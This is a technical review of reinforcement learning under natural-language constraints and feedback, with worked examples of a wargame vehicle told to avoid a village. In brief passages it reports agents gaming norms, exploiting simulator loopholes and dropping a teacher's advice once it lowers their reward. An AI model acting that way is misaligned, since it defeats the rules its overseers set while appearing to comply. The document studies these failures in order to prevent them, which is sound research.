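Yang and colleagues' agent has two parts, a constraint interpreter and a policy network. The interpreter reads the sentence and the squares in view. It produces a mask, which is a grid with a 1 on each forbidden square and a 0 on the others, and an estimate of how many violations the sentence allows. For "do not go through the village", a correct mask would have a 1 on every visible village square, and the estimate would be 0. For a sequential constraint, such as a ban on entering water after walking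 on grass, the interpreter also records where the agent has been, so that the water squares change from 0 to 1 once the ban applies. The policy network receives the view, the mask and a running count of violations beyond the limit, and chooses a move.

Yang and colleagues trained the interpreter before the policy. An agent moved at random through the training maps, and the interpreter learned to predict which squares each sentence forbade, using labels from the true cost function. The researchers then froze the interpreter and trained the policy with the costs it predicted. Their method first changes the policy to earn more reward and then moves it to the nearest policy that respects the limit, rather than using a multiplier. When they trained both parts at once, the policy learned from the interpreter's incorrect early predictions.

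One reason to treat a written prohibition as a constraint rather than a negative reward is that large negative rewards can destabilise training, to the point where an agent will not move. Another is that a policy trained on a reward that includes the penalty learns the task and the prohibition together, so designers who change the task have to start again. With a separate interpreter for the written prohibitions, they can keep what it has learned and retrain only the policy.

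Yang and colleagues tested this by changing the value of the key from 3 to −3, so the agent had to avoid it. They used new maps and 197 sentences that were not in the interpreter's training data, and they trained the policy on the new task without any cost signal from the environment. They compared the agent with a single network that received the sentence and the view together. In the grid, the agent with an interpreter earned more reward and had fewer violations above the limit for all three kinds of constraint. Across both versions of HazardWorld, the largest differences were 11 times the reward and 1.8 times fewer violations. The agent also handled several constraints at once, although it had trained with one at a time, because the researchers could add the masks together.

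The test used new wordings, but every underlying constraint had occurred in training, as had lava, water and grass. An agent trained on HazardWorld would not recognize a village. Yang and colleagues also describe the benchmark as far from solved, especially for complex constraints and for tasks that need planning or memory.

### Predicting the cost with language models

The interpreter could learn only because someone had already programmed the true cost function. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, removed this requirement. Their method compares the constraint with a description of what the agent is doing:

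1. GPT-3.5 condenses the person's constraint to a short statement of what it forbids.
2. A smaller language model converts this statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. A program with fixed templates describes the agent's situation in words, and the smaller model converts the description into an embedding as well.
4. If the two embeddings are similar enough, the program records a cost of 1, and otherwise 0.

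The agent then trains with an adaptive multiplier on these predicted costs. In the grid, the method caught 98% of violations, and 89.8% of its alarms were correct. It had caught 86.6% of violations before the researchers fine-tuned the smaller model on pairs of constraints with the same or different meanings.

On a map covered in lava except for one winding path, the agent violated its constraint an average of 3.2 times per episode when GPT-3.5 condensed the sentences and 6.8 times without that step, for about the same reward. Asking GPT-4 whether each situation violated the constraint worked less well than comparing embeddings, and asking GPT-3.5 worked worst. Language models have improved a lot since then, so asking them directly might now work better than comparing embeddings.

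In some tests, agents that learned from predicted costs were safer than agents that learned from the true ones. Lou and colleagues suggest that these agents became cautious because the program sometimes counted risky but permitted moves as violations. In the wargame, the equivalent would be a vehicle that also avoids the fields around the village. On one map, the constrained agents earned more reward than an agent trained for reward alone, because the reward shrank with time and they had learned to finish quickly, before they could run into hazards.

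These methods check one moment at a time, but some rules concern a whole episode. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Trajectory*, give the example "Don't drive car after you drink wine." They also wrote constraints that require arithmetic. In one, an agent has 10 health points and loses 3 each time it touches lava, so it can survive three touches but not four. They trained their model on episodes, each paired with a sentence that the episode violated. The model turns the agent's whole history of moves into one embedding and compares it with the sentence's embedding.

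With a rule like this, the cost arrives only at the last step, long after the drink. Dong and colleagues added a component that spreads a smaller cost over the earlier steps that led towards the violation. Agents trained this way violated their constraints up to four times less often than agents trained on the true cost function, while earning similar reward. Without this component, most of the advantage disappeared. The improvement came from assigning costs earlier, since the model could hardly identify violations more accurately than the true cost function. The trained model also worked in a second lava environment without further training, where agents violated constraints about as rarely as those trained on the true cost.

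Written constraints can also apply to language models, whose actions are the texts they produce. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) frames this as a constrained reinforcement-learning problem. A mapping translates a rule such as "Do not reveal private data" into a cost function, and the model must keep its expected total cost within a set limit.

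### Several agents and the Highway Code

A wargame usually has more than one vehicle, and a rule may concern how they affect each other. Wang, Fang and colleagues extended the embedding method to teams of agents in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (2026) and called the extended method SMALL. They also published LaMaSafe, a set of tests with three environments. In the first, two agents look for balls on a grid with lava, water and grass. In the second, simulated robots drive or walk to targets among obstacles. In the third, five agents share a motorway with five other vehicles and must follow rules from the UK Highway Code. Breaking a rule there has a cost of 1, and a collision has a cost of 5.

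SMALL corrects a weakness of similarity scores. "The vehicle has just left the village" closely resembles "do not go through the village", because both are about vehicles and villages, but it doesn't describe a violation. Wang and colleagues therefore give the constraint and the description to a second language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which outputs yes or no for whether the description violates the constraint. The cost is the similarity score if the output is yes and 0 if it is no. As before, a multiplier converts the costs into a penalty during training.

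The table gives results for two four-legged robots on the easiest obstacle course. The environment counted the violations, and the agents never saw these counts.

| Version | Reward | Violation cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, with the constraint as input only | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| SMALL | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| SMALL, with random numbers in place of the constraint | 13.9 | 34.5 |
| SMALL, without the yes-or-no answer | 5.1 | 4.8 |
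| SMALL, without simplified descriptions of the situation | 7.9 | 9.6 |

SMALL removed about three quarters of the violations but lowered reward by 7%. The version with random numbers shows that the content of the sentence made the difference. Without the yes-or-no answer, the robots committed slightly fewer violations but earned less than half the reward, because the program penalized them for situations that only resembled a violation. Wang and colleagues report markedly fewer violations of all four rules tested on the motorway, with rewards 10–15% lower in some cases.

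The ordinary agents are easier to beat than they appear, because they received the constraint as part of their input but nothing in their training encouraged them to obey it. Wang and colleagues did not include an agent trained on a hand-written cost function, so the experiment doesn't measure how much safety is lost by using language instead. SMALL also depends on a hand-written program that describes the situation in words. Wang and colleagues call this program brittle, and if it had no word for "village", no language model could detect a violation there.

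### Rules written in logic

An expert can avoid the uncertainty of embeddings by writing the rule in formal logic. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, calls this approach norm-guided reinforcement learning. The expert writes a normative system, which contains obligations, prohibitions and permissions, definitions of the terms in them, and an order of priority for cases where they conflict. The definitions have the form "A counts as B". The rule "keep out of built-up areas unless ordered in" might become:

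- Entering a built-up area is forbidden.
- Entering a built-up area is permitted if there is an order to enter it.
- Moving onto a village square counts as entering a built-up area.

At each step, a program lists facts about the current state, such as that the square ahead belongs to the village and that there is no order. It passes these facts and the norms to a theorem prover, a program that derives what follows logically from them. If the prover can derive that the agent's chosen action is forbidden, a second reward function gives −1; otherwise it gives 0. The agent keeps separate estimates for the two rewards, Q_x for the task and Q_N for the norms.

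Neufeld tried two ways to combine the estimates Q_x and Q_N. The first is a weighted sum, Q_x + wQ_N. The second is a ranking, in which the agent considers only the acts with the highest Q_N and picks the one with the highest Q_x among them. Neufeld proves that the size of the punishment does not affect which policies comply best with the norms, because doubling it doubles Q_N for every act and leaves the ranking unchanged. Designers who use the ranking therefore don't have to tune a number, but those who use the weighted sum still have to find a suitable w, which in the village example must exceed 1, just like the penalty p.

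The test used a small version of Pac-Man, on a 5-by-3 grid with one ghost. Pac-Man wins 500 points by eating all the food and loses 500 if the ghost catches him. After he eats a special pellet, he can eat the ghost for another 200 points. The norms require Pac-Man to be benevolent, and under the definitions, eating a ghost counts as eating a person, which is not benevolent. Neufeld also tested an earlier supervisor that uses the same prover to block forbidden moves during play. The table shows averages over 1,000 games. Both ways of combining the rewards led to the same policy.

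| Trained with norms | Supervisor during play | Games won | Score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Yes | No | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| No | Yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

Training the Pac-Man agent with the norms eliminated five sixths of the violations. The supervisor alone eliminated all of them, but the agent then lost most of its games because it had learned a plan that depended on moves it could no longer make. Neufeld compares this to a car that finds out it may not enter private land only when it reaches the edge, and then has to turn back. A car trained with the rule would have chosen another road at the start. The two methods work best together because training gives the agent a plan that fits the rules and the supervisor blocks the remaining violations.

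A larger maze with a blue and an orange ghost had too many states to store an estimate for each, so Neufeld approximated the estimates from a few features, such as the number of ghosts nearby. The weighted agent ate 0.034 ghosts per game instead of 1.669, and its average score fell from 1,546 to 1,228. The agent that ranked the norms first stood still in its starting position, where it couldn't violate any of them. The same might happen if a commander gave avoiding the village absolute priority over the mission.

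### What the expert has to supply

With free text, the expert only has to write a sentence. The designers have to write the program that describes situations, set the similarity threshold and choose the budget. They cannot tell by inspecting an embedding whether it represents the sentence correctly, so they find out by watching the agent.

Formal rules require work up front, because someone has to define every term using facts that the program can observe. In Neufeld's game, even "eating the ghost" had to be defined, for example as moving onto the square of a frightened ghost. Alcaraz (2026) builds on Neufeld's method in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* and notes that users often have to write such norms by hand. According to Alcaraz, it may be even harder to find the reasons that suspend a norm and the further reasons that bring it back into force, and the thesis includes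 an algorithm that extracts these reasons from data. In return for the work of formalizing rules, the expert gets a record of which rule each act violated.

In a normative system, a permission overrides a prohibition. When Neufeld added explicit permission to eat the blue ghost in the small game, the agent ate exactly as many ghosts as one trained without norms. In the larger maze, the agent ignored the permission because the feature it used counted nearby ghosts without regard to colour. The rule was correct, but the agent could not tell when the exception applied. After Neufeld replaced this feature with one for each colour, the agent ate 0.813 blue ghosts per game and 0.020 orange ones. A vehicle that perceives only "buildings nearby" would have the same trouble with a rule that allows farms and forbids villages.

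When a rule is written in free text, an exception is part of the sentence, and the language model may drop it. Wang and colleagues asked their model for one clear sentence without "extraneous modifiers", an instruction that could easily remove the last three words of "keep out of built-up areas unless ordered in". There is some evidence that exceptions can survive. Rule 264 of the Highway Code, which tells drivers to keep to the left lane unless they are overtaking, was among the rules with the largest drop in violations. But an agent that had learned never to overtake would also rarely violate that rule. The missing exception would show up only in the reward, and Wang and colleagues do not report how often their agents used the exception.

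Conflicts between rules are harder for both approaches. In HazardWorld, adding two masks forbids everything that either sentence forbids. If this blocks every route, the agent cannot tell which prohibition matters more. A normative system ranks its rules for such cases. Neufeld's example is a parent who must not speed but ought to when driving a dying child to hospital. The duty to the child takes priority, so speeding incurs no punishment. This seems right for the parent, but it is less satisfactory when the agent caused the conflict itself, because the agent then has no incentive to avoid such situations. Alcaraz has since found that agents can learn to game norms in a similar way.

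Neufeld's system also fails with rules about what to do after a violation. Suppose the expert writes "do not enter the village, but if you do, drive slowly". Taking the detour complies fully, entering slowly is bad, and entering at speed is worse. The prover derives that both ways of entering are forbidden, and the agent loses 1 point per violation either way. Since driving slowly takes longer, a vehicle that enters at all will do so at speed. Neufeld suggests graded punishments as a possible remedy. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) takes this approach when full compliance is impossible. It gives each norm a weight and selects the decision with the smallest total violation. The expert then has to decide how many broken speed rules equal one entry into a village.

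### What "safe" means

Nearly all of these papers call their agents safe, meaning that the agents violate constraints less often on average. Yang and colleagues state that they minimise violations in expectation and leave stricter standards to future work. Dong and colleagues note that their violation rate is "not absolute zero", and Wang and colleagues call the safety of their agents empirical rather than formal. *Physical AI* points out that limits on expected cost "cannot certify individual actions", and that sampling errors can push even an agent's average cost over its budget. A low average can't assure a commander that a particular vehicle will not enter a particular village today.

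A shield is a logical component that checks each of an agent's actions and blocks those that would violate a rule, both during and after training. It needs the rule stated in formal terms and a model of what each action will lead to. According to *Physical AI*, its guarantees hold only if that model is valid and the shield is always active. Tools for building shields are also scarce. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names only one program, TEMPEST, that can construct them for environments that involve chance, and its users previously had to connect it to their training software by hand.

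*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee. It trains language models under a stricter cost limit than the real one, then uses a separate safety test to check with high confidence that the trained model's cost is within the real limit. This is stronger than a low average in one experiment, but the cost comes from a model trained on human judgements. If that model, or the interpreter of a written constraint, has misidentified what the person wanted to forbid, the agent can stay within its limit and still do something the person wanted to forbid.

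Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, used written descriptions such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier" to help train simulated drivers. A model that compares images with text scored how well each camera image matched descriptions of good and bad driving. Matches with good driving added to the reward, and matches with bad driving were supposed to raise the multiplier before a collision happened. The share of episodes with more than four times the permitted cost fell from 31.6% to 19.4% in the hardest traffic but rose from 14.0% to 32.7% in the easiest.

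The scores did not rise before collisions and had almost no effect on the multiplier, so early warnings did not cause the improvement in hard traffic. Some of that improvement may have come from drivers that did very little. Episodes with no cost and hardly any reward made up 28.6% of the total, compared with 5.2% under the ordinary constrained method. Tetteh and Fleming also measured distance on a separate racing track, where no driver finished the route and those with lower costs had mostly just travelled less far.

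## Feedback that changes the policy directly

A penalty or cost changes an agent's behavior only after further training has changed what the agent expects from each action. Designers can also let advice change the agent's choice directly. When the wargame vehicle reaches the fork, "do not go through the village" can make the agent less likely to take the village road, whatever it has learned about the reward.

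### Advice as rules

*Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996) describes an early system of this kind, in which an observer watches the agent and occasionally makes suggestions in a simple programming language. *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)* (Nandivada, 2000), a lecture on an earlier paper about the system, gives an example rule for a video game: if an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north, move east and then north. A program builds the rule into the neural network that estimates the value of each action, by adding units that detect whether the conditions hold and raise the value of the recommended move. Later training can refine the rule like any other part of the network, or weaken it if it was bad.

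Agents without advice earned an average total reward of 1.32 after 3,000 training episodes, according to Nandivada. Agents that received one of four pieces of advice after the first 1,000 episodes earned between 1.72 and 2.01. Agents with a rule for eliminating enemies captured an average of 0.44 enemies instead of 0.15, and agents with a rule for escaping when surrounded survived for 46.2 actions instead of 32.7. Agents ended up with about the same reward whether the advice came at the start or after 2,000 episodes.

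*Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice* (Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues, 2004) describes giving advice to simulated footballers. Three players try to keep the ball from two opponents on a square field, earning reward for as long as they succeed. The player with the ball chooses between holding it and passing it. The researchers watched players train and wrote four rules to address some of the faults they saw. At each decision, an "advice unit" checks which rules apply. It adds 2.0 to the value of an action that a rule recommends and subtracts 2.0 from one that a rule discourages, and the player compares the totals.

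One rule was to hold the ball if no opponent was within 8 metres. Teams with this rule consistently kept the ball for longer than teams without advice, although they did not learn faster. Two rules about passing to unguarded teammates also helped. The fourth rule, the only prohibition, was not to pass along the edge of the field, and only one of its five training runs seemed to benefit. Combinations of rules usually worked less well than single rules, possibly because two rules that recommend different actions cancel out.

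Kuhlmann and colleagues wanted coaches to write in ordinary English, so they trained a program to translate English into CLANG, a formal language for football coaching. They trained it on 500 rules paired with English versions, and it translated about a third of new sentences completely correctly.

A player can also "unlearn" a rule. Suppose the wargame vehicle values the village road at 8 and the detour at 6, and an advice unit subtracts 3 from the road. The totals are 5 and 6, so the vehicle takes the detour. But training adjusts the total to match the return the agent gets. Whenever the vehicle tries the road while exploring, it earns 8, so training gradually raises the vehicle's own estimate for the road to 11. The total is then 11 − 3 = 8, and the advice no longer has any effect. This is useful in football, where the reward shows whether the coach was right. But a prohibition that lowers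 the agent's reward will lose its effect in the same way.

### Multiplying probabilities

Policy shaping keeps the advice separate from the agent's value estimates. The agent has a probability Pr_q(a) for each action a, based on its own experience, and the advice supplies another, Pr_c(a). The program multiplies them and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1:

Pr(a) = Pr_q(a) Pr_c(a) / Σ Pr_q(a′) Pr_c(a′)

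The sum runs over all available actions a′. In the table, the vehicle can take the road, take the detour or wait, and the advice comes from "do not go through the village".

| Action | Agent | Advice | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village road | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Detour | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.135 | 0.5625 |
| Wait | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.045 | 0.1875 |

The expert prohibited an action without saying what to do instead, so the advice gives the detour and waiting equal weight. Experience has made the agent three times as likely to take the detour as to wait. The resulting policy keeps that ratio, so the agent chooses between the two based on its experience.

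The agent's value estimates can still outweigh the advice if they strongly favour the road. Boltzmann exploration, a common way to turn value estimates into probabilities, makes each action's probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimated value and the temperature τ sets how random the choice is. With values of 8 for the road and 6 for the detour, and a temperature of 1, the road is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the detour before the advice is applied. The advice favours the detour by 4.5 to 1, so the road remains about 1.6 times as likely. At a temperature of 0.5, it remains about 12 times as likely. Advice that gives the road a probability of 0 would rule it out, but then no later experience could lead the agent to choose the road, even if the expert had made a mistake.

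### Carrying critique to new states

In the original form of policy shaping, the advice probabilities depend on how consistently people have praised or criticised an action in a given state. A person therefore has to start again on every new map. Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl (2017), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language*, used sentences to avoid this. Their method has four steps:

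1. Someone plays on one map and explains each move, for example "I am dodging the obstacle that is coming up beside me".
2. A neural network learns to reconstruct the player's surroundings and move from the sentence.
3. When the agent reaches a new state, a program searches the collected sentences for the one that best fits the agent's surroundings together with some possible move.
4. Given that sentence, the network assigns a probability to each move, and these probabilities become the advice in the policy-shaping formula.

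Harrison and colleagues ran their test in Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross rows of moving obstacles. They used simulated players so that they could control the number of mistakes in the explanations. A grammar based on sentences from real people generated the explanations, and the researchers made either 20% or 40% of them wrong. The network saw only the 3-by-3 grid of squares around the frog, so that it could not memorise the map.

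On three new maps, both agents that used language learned faster than an ordinary Q-learning agent. They also beat an agent that used the same recorded moves as positive feedback, but not the sentences. On one map, where actions sometimes failed at random, only the agents that used language had settled on a good policy after 25,000 episodes. The agent with more errors in its explanations did better than the other language agent on two of the maps, perhaps because the errors kept the network from fitting its training data too closely. The agent without sentences also lacked the neural network, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from language. A network trained on the moves alone might also have carried over to the new maps.

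Harrison and colleagues also weakened the advice over the course of training by making its probabilities more and more equal. Advice of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) leaves the agent's own probabilities unchanged. This fading lets the agent discard bad advice. It does no harm in Frogger, where the explanations and the reward both favour avoiding cars, but the wargame vehicle would go back to the village road once the advice had faded.

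### Advice that persists

Krening and Feigh (2019), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, say that a teacher may want an agent to learn faster or to do the task in a particular way. If the goal is faster learning, the advice can fade over time. But an agent that learns from reward may follow the teacher's instructions at first and later drop them for whatever earns more reward, which leaves the teacher feeling powerless.

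One method treats an instruction like a push that sets an object moving until friction stops it. If the teacher says "right", the agent moves right for a set number of steps. It also stores "right" for the state in which it heard the instruction and for every state it then passes through that has no advice yet. When it returns to one of these states, it follows the stored advice instead of its value estimates. A new instruction in the same state replaces the old one. Everywhere else, the agent learns from reward as usual.

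In the test game, the agent has to find an injured person and take him to the exit, past a radiation leak. With S = 5, two simulated instructions ("down" and "right") led the agent along the shortest path, which took 10 steps and earned 102 points in every episode. Four instructions led it around the radiation, which took 12 steps and earned 100 points in every episode. The agent thus followed the path its teacher wanted even though it earned 2 fewer points, the same trade-off that the village detour requires.

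Persistent advice can also spread mistakes. When a simulated teacher gave advice at random 20% of the time, the agent sometimes stored a direction that led into a wall and kept bumping into it for many episodes. Krening and Feigh expect a person would notice and correct this quickly.

Twenty-four people then trained both the Newtonian agent and a policy-shaping agent by voice. The Newtonian agent received only the words "up", "down", "left" and "right". The policy-shaping agent received free comments such as "That is a bad idea", which a program classified as positive or negative. Participants gave both agents similar numbers of remarks, but they finished training the Newtonian agent sooner, and it earned more reward. Participants also found the Newtonian agent less frustrating, more intelligent and clearer in how it used their input.

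The two agents received different kinds of remarks and also used them differently. The direction "right" contains more information than "good", so the study cannot show that persistent advice is better than weighted advice. It does give a reason to take frustration seriously. In earlier work, Krening and Feigh found that people become more frustrated when an agent follows advice only with some probability, as policy shaping does, because the agent seems to ignore them.

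After training, the agent no longer requires the teacher, but it still relies on its stored instructions, which cover only the states where it received or extended them. It would start with none on another map. Other researchers have used language feedback to train agents in BabyAI, a simple grid world. Researchers have also used corrections to bias the actions of robots whose policies no longer change, or stored the corrections for later tasks.

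### Imitating a revised answer

The systems described so far need something to connect the feedback with an action, such as a translation program or a list of four words. A language model can take the comment directly as input, and its action is also text, such as an answer, a computer program or a route plan. If the expert objects to its planned route through the village, the model can use the objection to write a second plan. It is harder to improve the model's first plan the next time, before anyone has commented.

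One solution is to train the model on its own revisions. In work by Scheurer and colleagues from 2022 and 2023, people commented on a model's summaries, and the model wrote revised versions. The researchers then trained it to produce the better revisions from the original request alone, so it no longer needed the comments after training.

People's comments often contain enough information for a revision. Ling and Fidler (2017), in *Teaching Machines to Describe Images via Natural Language Feedback*, collected comments on automatic image captions, such as "There is a dog on a sidewalk, not a cat." Of 2,999 comments about something that needed replacing, 2,664 mentioned the wrong word and 2,674 mentioned the right one. They had asked people to describe one mistake at a time and suggest a fix, and they used the comments to calculate rewards rather than to revise captions. The expert's remark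 about the village mentions only the fault, so the model would have to find the detour itself.

### The comment as an input

Imitation uses only the good revisions. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose a method that learns from every comment, including criticism and mixed judgements. They object to numerical rewards because very different comments can get the same score. For example, an answer that is "redundant but correct" and one that is compact but full of typos might both get 0.8.

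The method collects a model's answers and the comments on them, then trains the model to reproduce each answer from the request and the comment together. The model thus learns what kind of answer attracts what kind of comment. Afterwards, a user adds the comment they would like to be able to make, for example that the code is correct and efficient, and the model writes an answer to match. With enough training, the probability of an answer o to a request x, given a comment c, becomes:

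π(o | x, c) ∝ π_ref(o | x) × p(c | x, o)

Here π_ref is the original model, and p is the probability that someone would make comment c about answer o. The symbol ∝ means that the products must still be divided by their total, so the formula has the same form as policy shaping.

Suppose the original model plans the village road, the detour or a wait with the earlier probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The chance that the expert would write "good route, well away from civilians" might be 0.02, 0.6 and 0.1 for the three plans. The products are 0.012, 0.18 and 0.01, so a model that receives this comment as input plans the detour 89% of the time. If the original model never planned a detour, the detour's product would be 0 and no comment could make the model plan one.

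A second stage of training helps the model learn good answers that are rare. The model writes answers with a positive comment as input, then trains on those answers together with new comments about them. In pilot experiments, Luo and colleagues' method matched or surpassed strong methods that train on numerical scores. The comments can come from people or from language models that judge answers.

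After training, nobody has to comment on the answers, but the user still has to supply the comment they want. The correction works only while that comment is in the input. Given the opposite comment, the same model would favour bad answers, in this case routes through the village.

### Learning to do without the comment

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, aim for a model that needs no comment once training ends. During training, the model receives a request x₀ and writes an answer y₀. It then gets a comment and writes a revised answer y₁, with the request, the first answer and the comment (together x₁) as its input. A reward function R gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. The objective is the average score of answers written from the request alone:

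J(π) = E[ R(x₀, y) ], with y drawn from π(· | x₀)

Ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts maximises the sum of their rewards. A model can increase that sum by getting better at revising, without improving its first answers.

Song and colleagues' first method, self-distillation, trains the model to give the revised answer straight away. It moves the network's weights in the direction

A(y₁) ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀), where A(y₁) = R(x₀, y₁) − b

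averaged over the revised answers. The gradient ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀) is the direction that makes the revised answer more likely in response to the original request. If A is positive, training moves the weights that way, and if A is negative, it moves them the opposite way. The baseline b is the score that an answer has to beat.

The usual baseline is the average score of the revised answers. Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times. Two of its first answers are right, and all eight revised answers are right after the comments. The usual baseline is then 1, so A is 0 for every answer and the model learns nothing, although it still fails three quarters of the time without help. Song and colleagues instead use the average score of the first answers. This makes b 0.25, so each revised answer gets an A of 0.75. A wrong revision would get −0.25, so the model also learns from failed revisions,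 which plain imitation ignores.

Strictly, each revised answer should have a weight of π(y₁ | x₀) / π(y₁ | x₁), because the model wrote it after seeing the comment, while the objective concerns answers written without the comment. For a long text, this weight can become extreme because it is a product of one ratio per token (a word or part of a word). If each of 100 tokens is 10% less likely without the comment, the weight is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. Song and colleagues omit the weight. This biases the objective, but training was more stable and the results were better.

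Their second method, feedback modelling, uses ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts and also trains the model to predict the comment on its answer. This helps most when success is rare. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a model that learns from reward alone needs on the order of 1,000 attempts to get a usable signal, but every failed attempt still comes with a comment. After training, the model can also criticise and revise its own answers, though the improvement levels off after a few rounds.

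The table shows the scores of first answers after training. They range from 0 to 1, except for the stories, which a language model graded from 1 to 10.

| Task | Before training | Reward only | Both attempts, ordinary training | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
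| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Both methods more than doubled the reward-only score on the three puzzles, but they added only a few points in maths, where the test problems differed more from the training problems. Ordinary training over both attempts usually did no better than reward alone, as Song and colleagues expected. It did clearly better on Binary Matrix, so models sometimes apply what they learn from revising to their first answers.

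The content of the comments also mattered. Self-distillation worked less well when the researchers replaced them with a bare statement that the answer was correct or incorrect. A language model, Qwen3-235B, about 30 times the size of the model in training, wrote all of the comments. People could hardly comment on so many attempts. Their comments also might not work as well, since the artificial learner of Colas and colleagues gained less from people's advice than from a model's.

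### A comparison with reward alone

*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes GOLF, a method in which the model answers each request several times and a judge scores and criticises every answer. The model then reads all its failed answers and the criticisms together and writes a group of revisions. If nearly all the original answers failed, the program replaces one of them with a successful revision before training. The model also earns reward for revising well.

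Huang and colleagues compared GOLF with training on the same judge's scores without criticism. On six measures of chat and creative writing, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 50.2 with GOLF and 39.9 with scores alone. More than two fifths of that difference came from one measure, a win rate adjusted for answer length. For a Qwen model of the same size, the averages were 69.3 and 67.0. GOLF matched the score-only method's final performance in fewer than half as many training steps, which Huang and colleagues describe as a 2.2-fold gain in sample efficiency. But each step also includes a group of revisions, so the saving in computing time must be smaller.

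A simpler method, Critique-GRPO, uses the criticisms without combining failed answers. With it, the Llama model averaged 40.9 and the Qwen model 67.0, hardly different from training on scores alone. Written criticism therefore added little until GOLF combined it with other attempts and trained the model to revise. Qwen3-235B was again the judge, so people wrote none of the feedback. The trained model answers without feedback.

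### When the comment and the reward disagree

Song et al. and Huang et al. both use the reward to decide which revisions the model should learn from. That works if the comment explains how to get more reward, but following the expert's prohibition lowers the vehicle's reward. Suppose every first plan takes the village road and returns 8, and the expert's comment leads to a revised plan that takes the detour and returns 6. In self-distillation, the revised plan's advantage is A = 6 − 8 = −2, so training would make the detour less likely, the opposite of what the expert asked for. GOLF would use the detour for training only if the judge counted it as a success.

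The designers would first have to add the prohibition to the reward. With a penalty of 2 points per village step, the road returns 4 and the detour's A becomes 6 − 4 = 2. Training then favors the detour, and the comment helps the model find it sooner. Imitation doesn't need the penalty if people choose which revisions to keep. A feedback-conditioned policy doesn't need it either, because it learns from the comments without any reward.

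## Doctrine and expert feedback in simulated combat

Armed forces use combat simulations to train staff and to compare plans before an operation. A trained agent can command either side, but it is only useful if its units fight roughly as real ones would. Officers have written standards for this in doctrine, which sets out an armed force's principles for how its units should act, and in rules of engagement, which set out when they may use force. An agent that learns only from the outcome of battles has no access to either.

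### Why winning is not enough

Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent*, warn that units rewarded only for eliminating enemies may neglect their own casualties and their objectives. For example, a quick attack might destroy ten enemy units and lose six, while a careful one destroys eight and loses one. At one point per destroyed enemy, the quick attack scores 10 and the careful one 8, so the agent chooses the quick attack. If the designers subtract w points for each of the agent's own losses, the scores become 10 − 6w and 8 − w, and the agent chooses the careful attack once w exceeds 0.4. Doctrine does not specify w, just as the expert's sentence about the village did not specify a penalty.

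A year earlier, Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Based Military Decision Support Using Natural Language*, noted that their training did not account for doctrine. They wanted a strategy that would also work in real life, rather than the best one within the simulation. To illustrate the difference, they cited AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, which gained reward by controlling its units in more detail than any human commander could. But they warned against rewarding every step that doctrine recommends, because an agent trained that way would do only what its designers expected instead of finding new strategies.

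According to *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021), agents sometimes exploit loopholes in a simulator's dynamics and learn unrealistic behaviour. If an expert comments that no real vehicle could do what the agent did, the designers should repair the simulator rather than penalise the agent, because a penalty would leave the loophole open for the agent to use in some other way.

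### Orders and objectives in ReLeGSim

Researchers from Airbus Defence and Space and the German Army train agents in ReLeGSim, a turn-based wargame in which one side has to take an area that the other has to hold. Each side has a battalion of up to ten companies, and a single agent commands all of them. The agent sees only the enemy units that its own units have found.

Language enters the system in two places. The agent writes its orders in words, and a human operator gives the agent its objective in words. The system works as follows:

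1. The operator chooses a priority, such as keeping losses low, and can change it during the battle.
2. A program encodes the words and adds them to the agent's observations, alongside a map and tables of the forces on both sides.
3. The agent composes an order from a small vocabulary.
4. A parser reads the order, and hand-written scripts carry it out.
5. During training, the reward function for the current priority scores the result.

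The first version of the agent chose among 58,000 possible actions at every time step. In 2022, Möbius and colleagues replaced these actions with sentences of up to eight words from a vocabulary of 125. Unused words slowed training badly, so by 2023 they had cut the vocabulary to 22 tokens: the ten digits, three verbs ("attack", "move" and "observe"), two punctuation marks, and words for coordinates, units and kinds of support.

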